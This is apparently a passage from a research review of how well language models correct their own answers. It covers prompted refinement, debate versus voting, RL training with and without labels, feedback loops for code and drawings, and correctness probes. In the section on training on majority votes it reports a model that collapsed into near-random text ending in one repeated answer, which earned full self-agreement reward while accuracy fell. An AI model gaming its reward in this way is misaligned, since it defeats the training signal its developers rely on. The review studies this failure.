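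Telling a model to find problems in its answer may suggest that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tested three wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, including one that said the answer could be correct or incorrect. None of the wordings improved accuracy on GSM8K after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91%, a loss of one to three questions that could easily be chance. Llama 2 fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the wording.

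### Fairer baselines

Refinement also takes more model calls than a single answer. In these experiments, one round took three calls and two rounds took five, so a fair comparison has to allow the alternative method the same number. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

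Debate reached 83.2% accuracy after one round, which takes six responses, while a majority vote among six independent responses reached 85.3%. With nine responses, the number used after two rounds, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. The original debate study used 100 problems and compared debate with a vote among only three responses, which scored 82.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as another way of reaching a consensus than as correction.

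A poor first prompt can also make refinement look useful. In the word-list task from *Self-Refine*, the requirement to include all 20 to 30 words was clear in the feedback prompt but not in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, refinement raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls. When they changed the first prompt to tell the model to include all the words, one call gave 81.8% coverage, and refining that output lowered coverage to 75.1%.

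Kamoi and colleagues applied similar criticisms to the wider literature in a 2024 survey. They found no study in which a model successfully corrected its answers on general tasks when prompted to give itself feedback. Correction did work when reliable external feedback was available, when developers had trained models for it on a large scale, and on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those with answers that split into parts the model can check one by one.

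### The comparison on later models

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* repeated the comparison with five models from 2024 and early 2025. It used 709 four-option questions, each asking which line of reasoning leads to a given answer to a mathematics problem. In one condition, the models reviewed their answers unaided. In another, the researchers told them whether each answer was right and asked them to reconsider the wrong ones.

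| Model | First answer | After unaided review | After being told right or wrong | Wrong answers corrected when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 37.2% |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, started at 94.8% accuracy. With labels, it corrected 41.3% of its errors but scored only 1.1 points higher than it did with unaided review. Guessing among the three remaining options would correct 33.3% of errors. Mistral Large and Llama corrected a much smaller share, so reliably telling them that an answer was wrong was often not enough for them to find the right one. Much of their gain from labels came from keeping answers that were already right.

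When the models reviewed their answers without correct-answer labels, they were 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. But accuracy barely changed, because there were several right answers for every wrong one, and a changed wrong answer often became a different wrong answer.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* attributes this failure to a lack of outside information, but its human comparison counts against that explanation. Crowdworkers who reviewed their answers under the same instructions, also without outside information, improved from 83.0% to 88.0%. A second task was to predict the score out of ten that accompanied a film review. People reduced their squared error by 18%, while all five models increased theirs by 5% to 29%. Part of that increase came from the prompt, which asked the reviewer to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. A neutral prompt made the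 increase smaller but did not eliminate it.

Larger surveys of unaided revision found more mixed results than the 2023 studies. Zhang tested 82 combinations of open-weight model and task, and accuracy fell after revision in 39. Losses were most common on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Zhang also tried five revision instructions on BoolQ with 11 models. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral wording. Instructions that more strongly encouraged models to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

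Some of the large gains in that survey probably reflect poor first answers. Llama 3.1 8B's gain on GSM8K, for example, started from an accuracy of only 17.4%. The same model reached 89.6% in the best-of-three test by Li and colleagues, whereas three attempts at 17.4% accuracy could solve at most about 52% of the problems. Something in Zhang's setup, perhaps the prompt or a length limit, must have lowered the accuracy of the first answers. Zhang's own checks found a similar problem in another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which reached its token limit on 650 of 1,319 first attempts. A second pass can help in such cases by giving the model another chance to finish.

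Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested seven models, several of them more recent, on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Only three models did not lose accuracy when they revised their answers repeatedly. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini showed no net change. The other four, including GPT-5, got worse. The two groups differed in their corruption rate, which was below 0.5% for the three models that held their accuracy.

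Liu and Meng then changed the corruption rate directly, which makes their evidence stronger than a comparison between models. Their "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising, cut GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower the score by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models whose corruption rate was already very low. It stopped models from spoiling correct answers but fixed almost no wrong ones, and Liu and Meng think that higher correction rates will probably require training.

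The 0.5% boundary describes those seven models on those tasks. It cannot hold in general, because a model with more wrong first answers can corrupt a larger share of its right ones and still improve. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Mistral Large changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones on one kind of logic puzzle, but its accuracy still rose from 34.6% to 65.0%.

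### Tasks that models can check for themselves

That puzzle was SAT, in which the solver must find true or false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula, so a model that checks carefully has something close to a label of its own. Revision improved the SAT results of all five models that Stav and colleagues tested, removing about two thirds of their errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

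Results were less consistent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily a solver could verify an answer to each subtask. Subtasks with higher ratings tended to show larger gains (rank correlation of 0.65). Subtasks that scored low on both verifiability and reasoning, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss.

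The gains on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, have a different explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it abandoned 77% of its right first answers. The three other weaker models abandoned between 52% and 63% of theirs. At these accuracies, many of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, and revision mostly replaced one guess with another. Accuracy could still rise because more than 80% of the first answers were wrong.

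Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with a single first answer, not with a majority vote using the same number of model calls, so their evidence does not yet meet the standard that Huang and colleagues applied to debate. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of correction methods that includes trained systems, reports that a plain instruction to reason step by step was competitive with them in accuracy and efficiency. It also reports that extra correction helped little with models that already reason at length.

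The newest models still introduce errors as well as correct them when they review their choices. *SIRIS* (November 2026) tests whether a model can tell when an error in a simulator undermines a recommendation based on that simulator. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a net gain of two. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were already good at rejecting bad recommendations before review, and improved mainly by restoring sound ones they had wrongly abandoned.

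Models also fall short when they choose among their own solutions without labels. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, models wrote eight solutions to each of 86 competition problems and then tried to pick a correct one. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems, which is what it would have scored if it had chosen with perfect labels. It scored 41.9% using its own judgement. Its improvement over a single attempt was 36% of what perfect labels would have given, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's was 43%.

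Pooling several judgements may not solve the problem. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) sampled nine responses in each round and continued revising if the model judged any, most or all of them wrong. Revision still generally broke more answers than it fixed over repeated rounds. Repeated sampling averages out random mistakes in a model's judgement, but not mistakes it makes every time.

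### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to correct

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* bases its hypothesis that better models make deeper errors on a comparison of three models. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors unaided and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29.1%. DeepSeek's chat model, which solved far more problems at the first attempt, corrected 16.7%.

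The DeepSeek figure is based on five corrections out of 30 errors, and its 95% confidence interval (6% to 35%) overlaps those of both other models. The models also classified their own errors as calculation slips or failures of understanding, so the evidence for "depth" depends on their knowledge of their own errors, which is in question.

Other results contradict this or are mixed. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, models were told which answers were wrong, and the two with the best first answers also corrected the largest shares of their errors. In the data from Stav and colleagues, the Gemini Pro models were much stronger than Mistral Large and corrected a larger share of their errors on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the non-multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini corrected 9% and Mistral 15%. Strong models gain less at least partly because they have fewer errors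 to fix, and there is only weak evidence that each error is harder to fix.

### Moving the labels into training

Most of these experiments asked existing models to revise their answers. The main reply is that developers can train a model to revise well. An influential early attempt was SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model answers a problem and then always makes a second attempt, with no feedback in between. Training rewards a correct second answer, adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, and penalises the reverse.

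A model could earn most of that reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to correct mistakes. SCoRe therefore begins with a training stage that improves the second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to the original model's. The trained model can revise its answers without labels, but training requires them because every reward depends on comparing an answer with a reference.

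The same is true of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out the basic procedure. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The size and direction of the training signal for a solution y is its advantage,

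A(y) = r(y) − average reward for that problem.

If 8 of 32 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right solution then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. The formula has no term for revision, but training will reinforce checking and revisiting steps if doing so leads to right answers more often.

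*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) gave a model partly finished solutions, some with a planted error, and recorded whether it continued with a word such as "wait", both before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model did so after 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of those without. After training, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word became a better sign of an error, although the model also interrupted sound reasoning more often. Reasoning models have usually done some checking before they answer, which may be why a separate request to review the answer adds little.

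Other methods train the checking step explicitly. *S²R* (2025) trains models to verify an answer and then correct it, and compares two ways of verifying. When Llama 3.1 8B solved the problem again and compared the results, it accepted 87.3% of right first answers and rejected 67.0% of wrong ones. When it examined the existing solution instead, it rejected more of the wrong answers (78.2%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (77.3%). For a model that is usually right, solving again is the better way to decide which answers to revise, because it is about 5.3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, compared with about 3.4 times for examining the solution.

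Researchers can also use labels before deployment without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues collect training questions that a model keeps getting wrong, and have a stronger model explain each error and give a corrected solution. They discard incorrect solutions and store the rest. For a new question, the system retrieves similar cases to help the model judge its answer and, if necessary, start again. The model sees no label for the new question, but it draws on a library that the researchers built using reference answers and the stronger model.

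All of these methods use labels only during training, on problems with known answers, and then apply what the model has learned to problems without labels. This is an advance over a loop that needs the answer to the question being solved. How well the learned behaviour carries over depends on how closely the new problems resemble the training problems.

### Training on majority votes

Shafayat and colleagues tried to remove the labels from training as well. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, has the model write 32 solutions to each problem and treats the most common final answer as the reference. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. This works as long as the majority answer is right more often than a typical single solution, which is also why voting helps at inference.

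One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a small mathematics model, without correct-answer labels on each of three collections of problems. On competition problems it had not seen, the model's peak accuracy was about double its original accuracy in each case. For two of the collections, this matched training with true labels. For the third and hardest, 17,398 problems called DAPO, it was about three quarters of the final accuracy of labelled training.

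After about 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO without correct-answer labels, the model's test accuracy began to fall while its reward for agreeing with itself rose sharply. Shafayat and colleagues found that its outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The model was rewarded for matching the majority of its 32 answers to a problem, so giving the same answer every time earned full reward. With true labels, accuracy kept improving slowly over the same period.

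A milder version of the problem can arise on any question that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions share one wrong answer, five have the right answer, and seven have various other wrong answers. Only the seven get the correct reward, which is zero. The five right solutions also earn nothing and the 20 earn a reward, so training makes the shared error more common.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how the accuracy of majority-vote rewards changes during training. When an earlier majority-vote method was applied to Qwen3 1.7B, about 95% of rewards were correct at the start, largely because the wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the majority answer and received no reward. As training made the model more consistent, fewer wrong answers differed from the majority, and the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%. The majority answer was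 right for around 70% of the problems throughout, so the model became more certain of its answers without the vote becoming more accurate.

Several remedies delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training close to the best point by tracking accuracy on 1% of DAPO, which requires labels for fewer than 200 problems. They also succeeded when they took majority answers once from the original model and kept them fixed, so that the model could not change its own target during training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also worked, even when they judged ease by how strongly the original model's answers agreed with one another. This leaves out the problems on which the majority answer is least reliable, which may also be the ones the model could learn the most from.

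CoVerRL adds a verifier, which is the same model given different instructions. The verifier learns to accept the most common answer to a problem and reject the rarest one. If it rejects most of the solutions that reach the most common answer, the system drops that problem from training. The verifier's training labels are noisy because some of the most common answers are wrong. But it has to judge the reasoning rather than count votes, so it can learn to spot some errors that many solutions share. On Qwen3 1.7B, the accuracy of the most common answers rose from 75% to 88% during training.

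The resulting models also had some success at revising their answers. Across four benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 43.8% on its first answers and 45.8% after checking and revising them, with no correct-answer labels in this training or at inference. The same model trained on majority votes alone scored 41.1% both before and after revision. These models were small, and they were trained on mathematics problems whose final answers a program can compare and count. The training did not always improve verification in other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy at judging its own answers fell from 56.9% before the training to 55.2% after it.

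## Experiments with exact or near-exact feedback: what a correct verdict does not fix

A correct-answer label shows that an answer is wrong, but not which step went wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters to know where the error is. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. For four of the puzzles, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they almost always agreed. For the fifth, which involves closing brackets in the right order, a program did most of the marking.

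The researchers asked five models to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly for 52.9% of solutions when it judged one step at a time. PaLM 2 answered correctly for no more than 25% of its own solutions.

PaLM 2 then received the true location of the error. It kept the steps before the error, rewrote the wrong step until the result differed from the original (with at most eight tries), and continued to a new answer. For comparison, the same procedure was run from a randomly chosen step.

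| Puzzle | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Even when given the true location of the error, PaLM 2 corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers on every puzzle, so "can correct them" in the paper's title is an overstatement. On four of the puzzles, random locations produced roughly half the gain that true ones did, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from trying again.

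The procedure also made some right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. When sorting four words, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of the order in its fourth step, then put it back in its final answer. Rewriting such steps sometimes produced a wrong answer, which a right-or-wrong label would prevent. The estimates of this loss are rough, since most puzzles had only 45 solutions with right answers. Taken at face value, the rates for swapped objects imply that the procedure would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% for a weaker model, but lower it from 99% to 92.8% for a stronger one.

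Refinement can therefore fail at detection, diagnosis or revision. In a detection failure, the checker misses an error or reports one that isn't there. In a diagnosis failure, the answer is correctly flagged as wrong, but the model doesn't identify why. In a revision failure, the model has the right diagnosis but still doesn't produce a correct answer. A correct-answer label fixes only detection failures. It can still make up for the other two if the model happens to produce the right answer on a later attempt, because the loop then stops there.

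Tyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate a substitute for the true error location would have to be. They mixed true locations with wrong ones. For most puzzles, once 60% to 70% of the locations were right, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers lost. They then trained a small classifier on four of the puzzles and tested it on the fifth, holding out each puzzle in turn. It found the right location in 6% to 38% of solutions, which beat prompting PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles but was still well below 60%.

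### Supplying the diagnosis

Programming makes it easier to study diagnosis separately, because tests can detect the errors. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain why its programs failed their tests and then repair them. When they replaced GPT-4's explanations with human-written ones, the share of programs it repaired rose from 33.3% to 52.6%, though almost half still failed. GPT-4 made the repairs in both cases, so the improvement came from better diagnosis.

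*FeedbackEval* (2025) compared several types of feedback on the same code-repair tasks. A mixture of types worked best, followed by advice from a model that had access to the correct solution.

Smaller models seem to depend more on feedback that describes the problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether models could fix flawed responses with and without such feedback. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model resolved 70% of the problems without the feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%, so it still left 47% of the problems unresolved when given a description of them.

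### Repeated attempts at the same program

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested repeated code repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four programming benchmarks. The first repair accounted for 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed.

The researchers sampled several initial programs for each problem. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover when another initial program for the same problem had passed as when all of them had failed. Recovery was thus concentrated on problems the model could already solve some of the time, where writing a new program and testing it might also have worked.

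Among the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed the same for ten attempts when the model saw only the latest critique, and about 49% did when it saw the full history. Showing the full history didn't improve the recovery rate overall, and lowered it by 7.5 percentage points on one of the harder benchmarks. The repeated programs are hard to reconcile with the constant-rate formula, in which a perfect verifier eventually brings accuracy to 100%, because a model that keeps writing the same wrong program has a correction rate of zero on that problem.

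Repair based on test results is still worth doing. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at basic programming problems and passed any execution errors back to them. All seven improved. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but struggled with errors in the logic or algorithm. One likely reason is that a crash report usually names a line and a cause, while a wrong output shows little more than that the code failed. In the same study, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily from round to round, and the others levelled off early.

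Coding agents often leave their code alone after running it. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), commercial agents edited their code after a test run in 49.2% of cases. The figure was 67.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 31.0% for OpenAI's Codex. An agent has no reason to edit a patch that already works, so a low figure isn't necessarily a fault. But when a run exposed an error, the agents often failed to fix it correctly.

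### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to give models a good diagnosis of every wrong answer. When a solver model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, for some question sets, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver then tried again with all its earlier answers and feedback in view, for up to ten rounds. The solver never revised a right answer, so accuracy could not fall.

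The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning. Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were below the accuracy they would reach if they made full use of the feedback, by 15% to 25% on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and by 3% to 8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

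With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the competition problems, 26.7 points higher than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with detailed feedback and 85.9% with bare verdicts. GPQA questions have only four options, so avoiding the rejected ones would have given 100%. On other multiple-choice sets, models repeatedly chose one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. In these cases, the models failed to use even the verdict "wrong", which they could have done without diagnosing the error.

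Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the two Claude versions' remaining errors on four question sets to find out why they persisted. It classified 63% to 100% of the errors, depending on the set and version, as failures to follow clear, accurate feedback. Poor feedback accounted for up to 31%, so access to the correct answer did not guarantee good feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of o4-mini's classifications.

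Making the models' sampling more random did little to reduce the problem. Having a model write 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The experiments also did not reveal why models got stuck. None of the following predicted where a model would get stuck: its confidence in its first answer, the popularity of the topic, or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

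### Feedback that lists every error

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks for which a program can report everything that is wrong, because a written critique can always be unclear. One type of task required an exact number of words and certain fixed phrases, another required particular words, often in particular positions, and a third required a given number of sentences, along with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. Each type had 480 tasks, and models could revise up to eight times. If a text was the wrong length, the report gave the current count, the target and the number of words to add or delete. The same rules decided whether the text passed.

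Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92.8%. The strongest models therefore almost never failed at revision on these tasks. But deleting seven words is much easier than repairing a proof, so the result may not carry over to tasks where the correction itself is hard.

Size alone did not explain the differences. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time and the larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. Better first drafts did not fully explain Llama's advantage either. On 240 word-count tasks, pairs of models revised identical drafts. Starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%.

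Some models hardly responded to the correction. When the researchers kept a draft fixed and varied how many words they asked the model to add or delete, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words for every request tested between deleting ten and adding twenty. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it.

As in the programming study, failed runs were repetitive. Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of them contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Among word-count runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the remaining error.

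Jiang, Liu and colleagues then tested whether the conversation history kept models repeating themselves. They took word-count runs that had begun to repeat and removed everything except the task, the current draft and its error report. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to stop repeating at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the increases were 49 points and 5 points, and final success reached 8.3%. When the models stopped repeating a wrong draft, they mostly wrote new drafts that were also wrong.

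### Drawing the answer on the image

In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) went further and showed a model, Qwen3-VL 4B, its own answer. The model had to place a box around the object that a phrase described. A program then drew that box in red on the image, and the model examined it and gave a new one. The researchers trained two versions of the model to do this, one on worked examples of correction and the other with additional reinforcement learning.

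The test used 505 images and replaced the model's own red box with the true one for a single round of revision. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The first boxes from the two versions of the model had an average overlap with the correct answer of 0.72 and 0.71. After revision with the true box on the image, the averages fell to 0.64 and 0.68, so revision made the boxes worse on average even when the model was shown the answer. With the model's own box, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.67. Revision with the true box corrected 14% to 18% of initial misses, compared with 11% to 13% with the model's own box.

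However, the researchers did not tell the model that the red box was correct. Their standing instruction was to look for errors in it, and the model's own first answer was still in the context. The experiment shows that the model didn't pick up the right answer from the image, but it doesn't show whether the model would ignore an answer presented as correct. A deliberately wrong box also had little influence on where the model put its new box, yet it lowered the overlap by another 0.06 to 0.08.

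In the same study, the trained models' high scores depended on using the label to choose among attempts. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5. The untrained model scored 79.6% with its first box. Both trained versions scored 82.0% when the researchers used the true box to pick the best of three attempts, but 64.0% and 73.9% when they took the last attempt instead. Without the true box, no stopping rule did better than keeping the first attempt. An earlier version of the paper had reported the 82.0% as a success for the method.

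### Checkers that accept too soon

Drawings, like essays, have no exact checker, but a requested change to a drawing has a more definite target. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studied edits to diagrams written in TikZ, a language that describes drawings in code. A typical instruction might be to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark. Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3-VL 30B made the edit, and a checker scored and criticised the result. This repeated until the checker gave full marks or five rounds had passed. Eight people rated the drawings.

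The most accurate checker, based on Gemini, passed 95% of Gemini's perfect edits, but 29% of the edits it passed were imperfect. When Qwen checked its own edits, about 70% of those it passed were imperfect. Each mistaken pass ends the loop with the error still in place, so allowing more rounds would not help.

The researchers also built a checker that compared each drawing with versions that people had rated perfect. The checker is close to a label because it gives an accurate score without an explanation. With it, Gemini went from about 75 perfect edits on the 100 tasks to as many as 85, while written feedback added at most about five. Gemini's main problem was recognizing that an edit was still imperfect, since it could often complete the edit if the loop did not stop too early.

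Qwen improved most when it also received a diagnosis. It began with 20 to 24 perfect edits. That rose to 28 to 30 with either the accurate score or a fixed message saying the edit had not been applied, and to 33 to 36 with Gemini's written comments. Even correct comments sometimes failed, because Qwen applied only part of them, merely reformatted the code, or changed nothing. Reux and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a checker's verdicts and its advice separately.

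### Checkers that reject correct work

Coding systems without a complete test suite often make their own tests. A model writes a simple reference program, and the system compares other programs' outputs with the reference's outputs. If the reference is wrong, correct code will appear to fail. Systems that use a model's opinion instead of tests can also judge correct code to be wrong. In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted such mistakes on 182 competition problems. They tested TextGrad, a method in which a model critiques and revises its own work. With GPT-5.2, it criticised already correct code on an average of 113 problems, about as many as GPT-5.2 had solved at the first attempt.

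ExeCRE tries to filter out unreliable references. The model writes ten slow but simple programs for a problem, and the system runs them on hundreds of random inputs. It then estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement, using Dawid–Skene, a statistical method designed to combine the judgements of people who disagree. The system uses the best program as a reference only if its score is at least 0.95. Otherwise it relies on the problem's public tests.

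Dong and colleagues use a coupon example to show why a majority vote is not enough. The coupon is valid for a subtotal of at least 25 and at least three items. Three programs apply the rule correctly, two wrongly reject a subtotal of exactly 25, and two wrongly reject exactly three items. If an order has exactly three items and a subtotal of exactly 25, all four faulty programs reject it and outvote the three correct ones. Comparing the programs across all the inputs shows that the two faulty pairs fail in different situations.

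With GPT-5.2, ExeCRE reduced the number of problems with false alarms from 113 to 14. Final accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 69.9% for TextGrad and 62.7% for a single attempt. The gain over TextGrad is small for such a large drop in false alarms, so GPT-5.2 must have kept most of its correct programs working despite the false alarms. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the filter accepted no reference for almost half of the problems, and about 13% of the references it did accept were wrong.

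False alarms can also keep a loop running indefinitely. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) had models review and patch the same code until they found no more bugs, and documented cycles in which the models kept fixing bugs that did not exist. These cycles were more common when the models made small edits than when they rewrote whole files. The paper also identified a pattern in the models' activations that corresponded to "buggy code". The pattern appeared when a model reported a bug, whether or not the bug existed, so using it to detect errors would repeat the model's false alarms.

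## Probing studies: how well activations reveal whether an answer is right

A correctness probe that replaces a label has to track whether the answer is right even when the model would misjudge it, a requirement that doesn't apply to the "buggy code" pattern.

### Building a probe

Researchers have the model answer questions whose answers they can check. They label each answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0) using a test suite, an answer key or another model. For each answer, they also save the model's activations at one token and layer as a list of a few thousand numbers, h. The token might be the last one of the question, the last one of the answer, or the line break after the answer.

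The usual classifier is logistic regression, which computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. There are often more coefficients than labelled answers, so researchers usually add a penalty for large coefficients to stop the probe from memorising its training data.

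The last step is to test the probe on answers that were not used to train it. Two mistakes can inflate the test score. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by relying on features of the question. And if researchers try dozens of layers and report the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck, so they should choose the layer using separate data.

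This procedure uses labels once, to fit and test the probe. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) fitted each probe on 512 examples of each class. Scoring a new answer then takes a few thousand multiplications and no label. If new questions differ too much from the old ones, someone has to label more answers.

### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

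A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait", and tries another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used words like "wait" to split the models' reasoning into pieces. Gemini 2.0 Flash found and graded the intermediate answer in each piece, and the researchers trained a probe to predict from the last-layer activations at the piece's final token whether that answer was correct. They did this for six open models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles, with at most 1,000 training problems per set. The probe could include a small extra layer, but in many cases a linear probe was enough.

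For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, AUROC was 0.82 on school arithmetic (GSM8K), 0.84 on harder problems (MATH), 0.80 on AIME competition problems and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. A larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

The scores were also fairly well calibrated. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of right answers when answers are grouped by score, ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across models and datasets. The accuracy results were less favourable. The Llama probe classified at most 79% of the MATH answers correctly, while always predicting "right" would have been correct for about 77%.

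Zhang and colleagues then used the Llama probe to end the reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the model kept its original 88.6% accuracy on MATH and wrote 19% fewer tokens. With 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer and scored 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

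The probe therefore saved computation without raising accuracy, whereas a perfect label would do both.

### An error signal after the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied activations during a complete round of self-correction. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, answered 7,227 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, Y or N. Finally, they asked it for the correct answer. They used labels only to grade the results.

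Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The reported significance test depends only on how many answers changed in each direction, and its value implies that about 310 wrong answers became right and 40 right answers became wrong. That is about 18% of the wrong answers and less than 1% of the right ones. Few right answers were lost because Gemma accepted 98% of them, but it also accepted 68% of its wrong answers.

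Part of the gain may come from the prompts. Gemma had to give its first answer in a few words without reasoning, while its second answers were often longer and included some reasoning. Gemma might have achieved some of the improvement on its first attempt if allowed to reason at similar length. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in the word-list task.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at the line break right after the answer, when the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a verdict. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of Gemma's stated confidence and of a classifier that combined several other signals, such as the answer's token probabilities.

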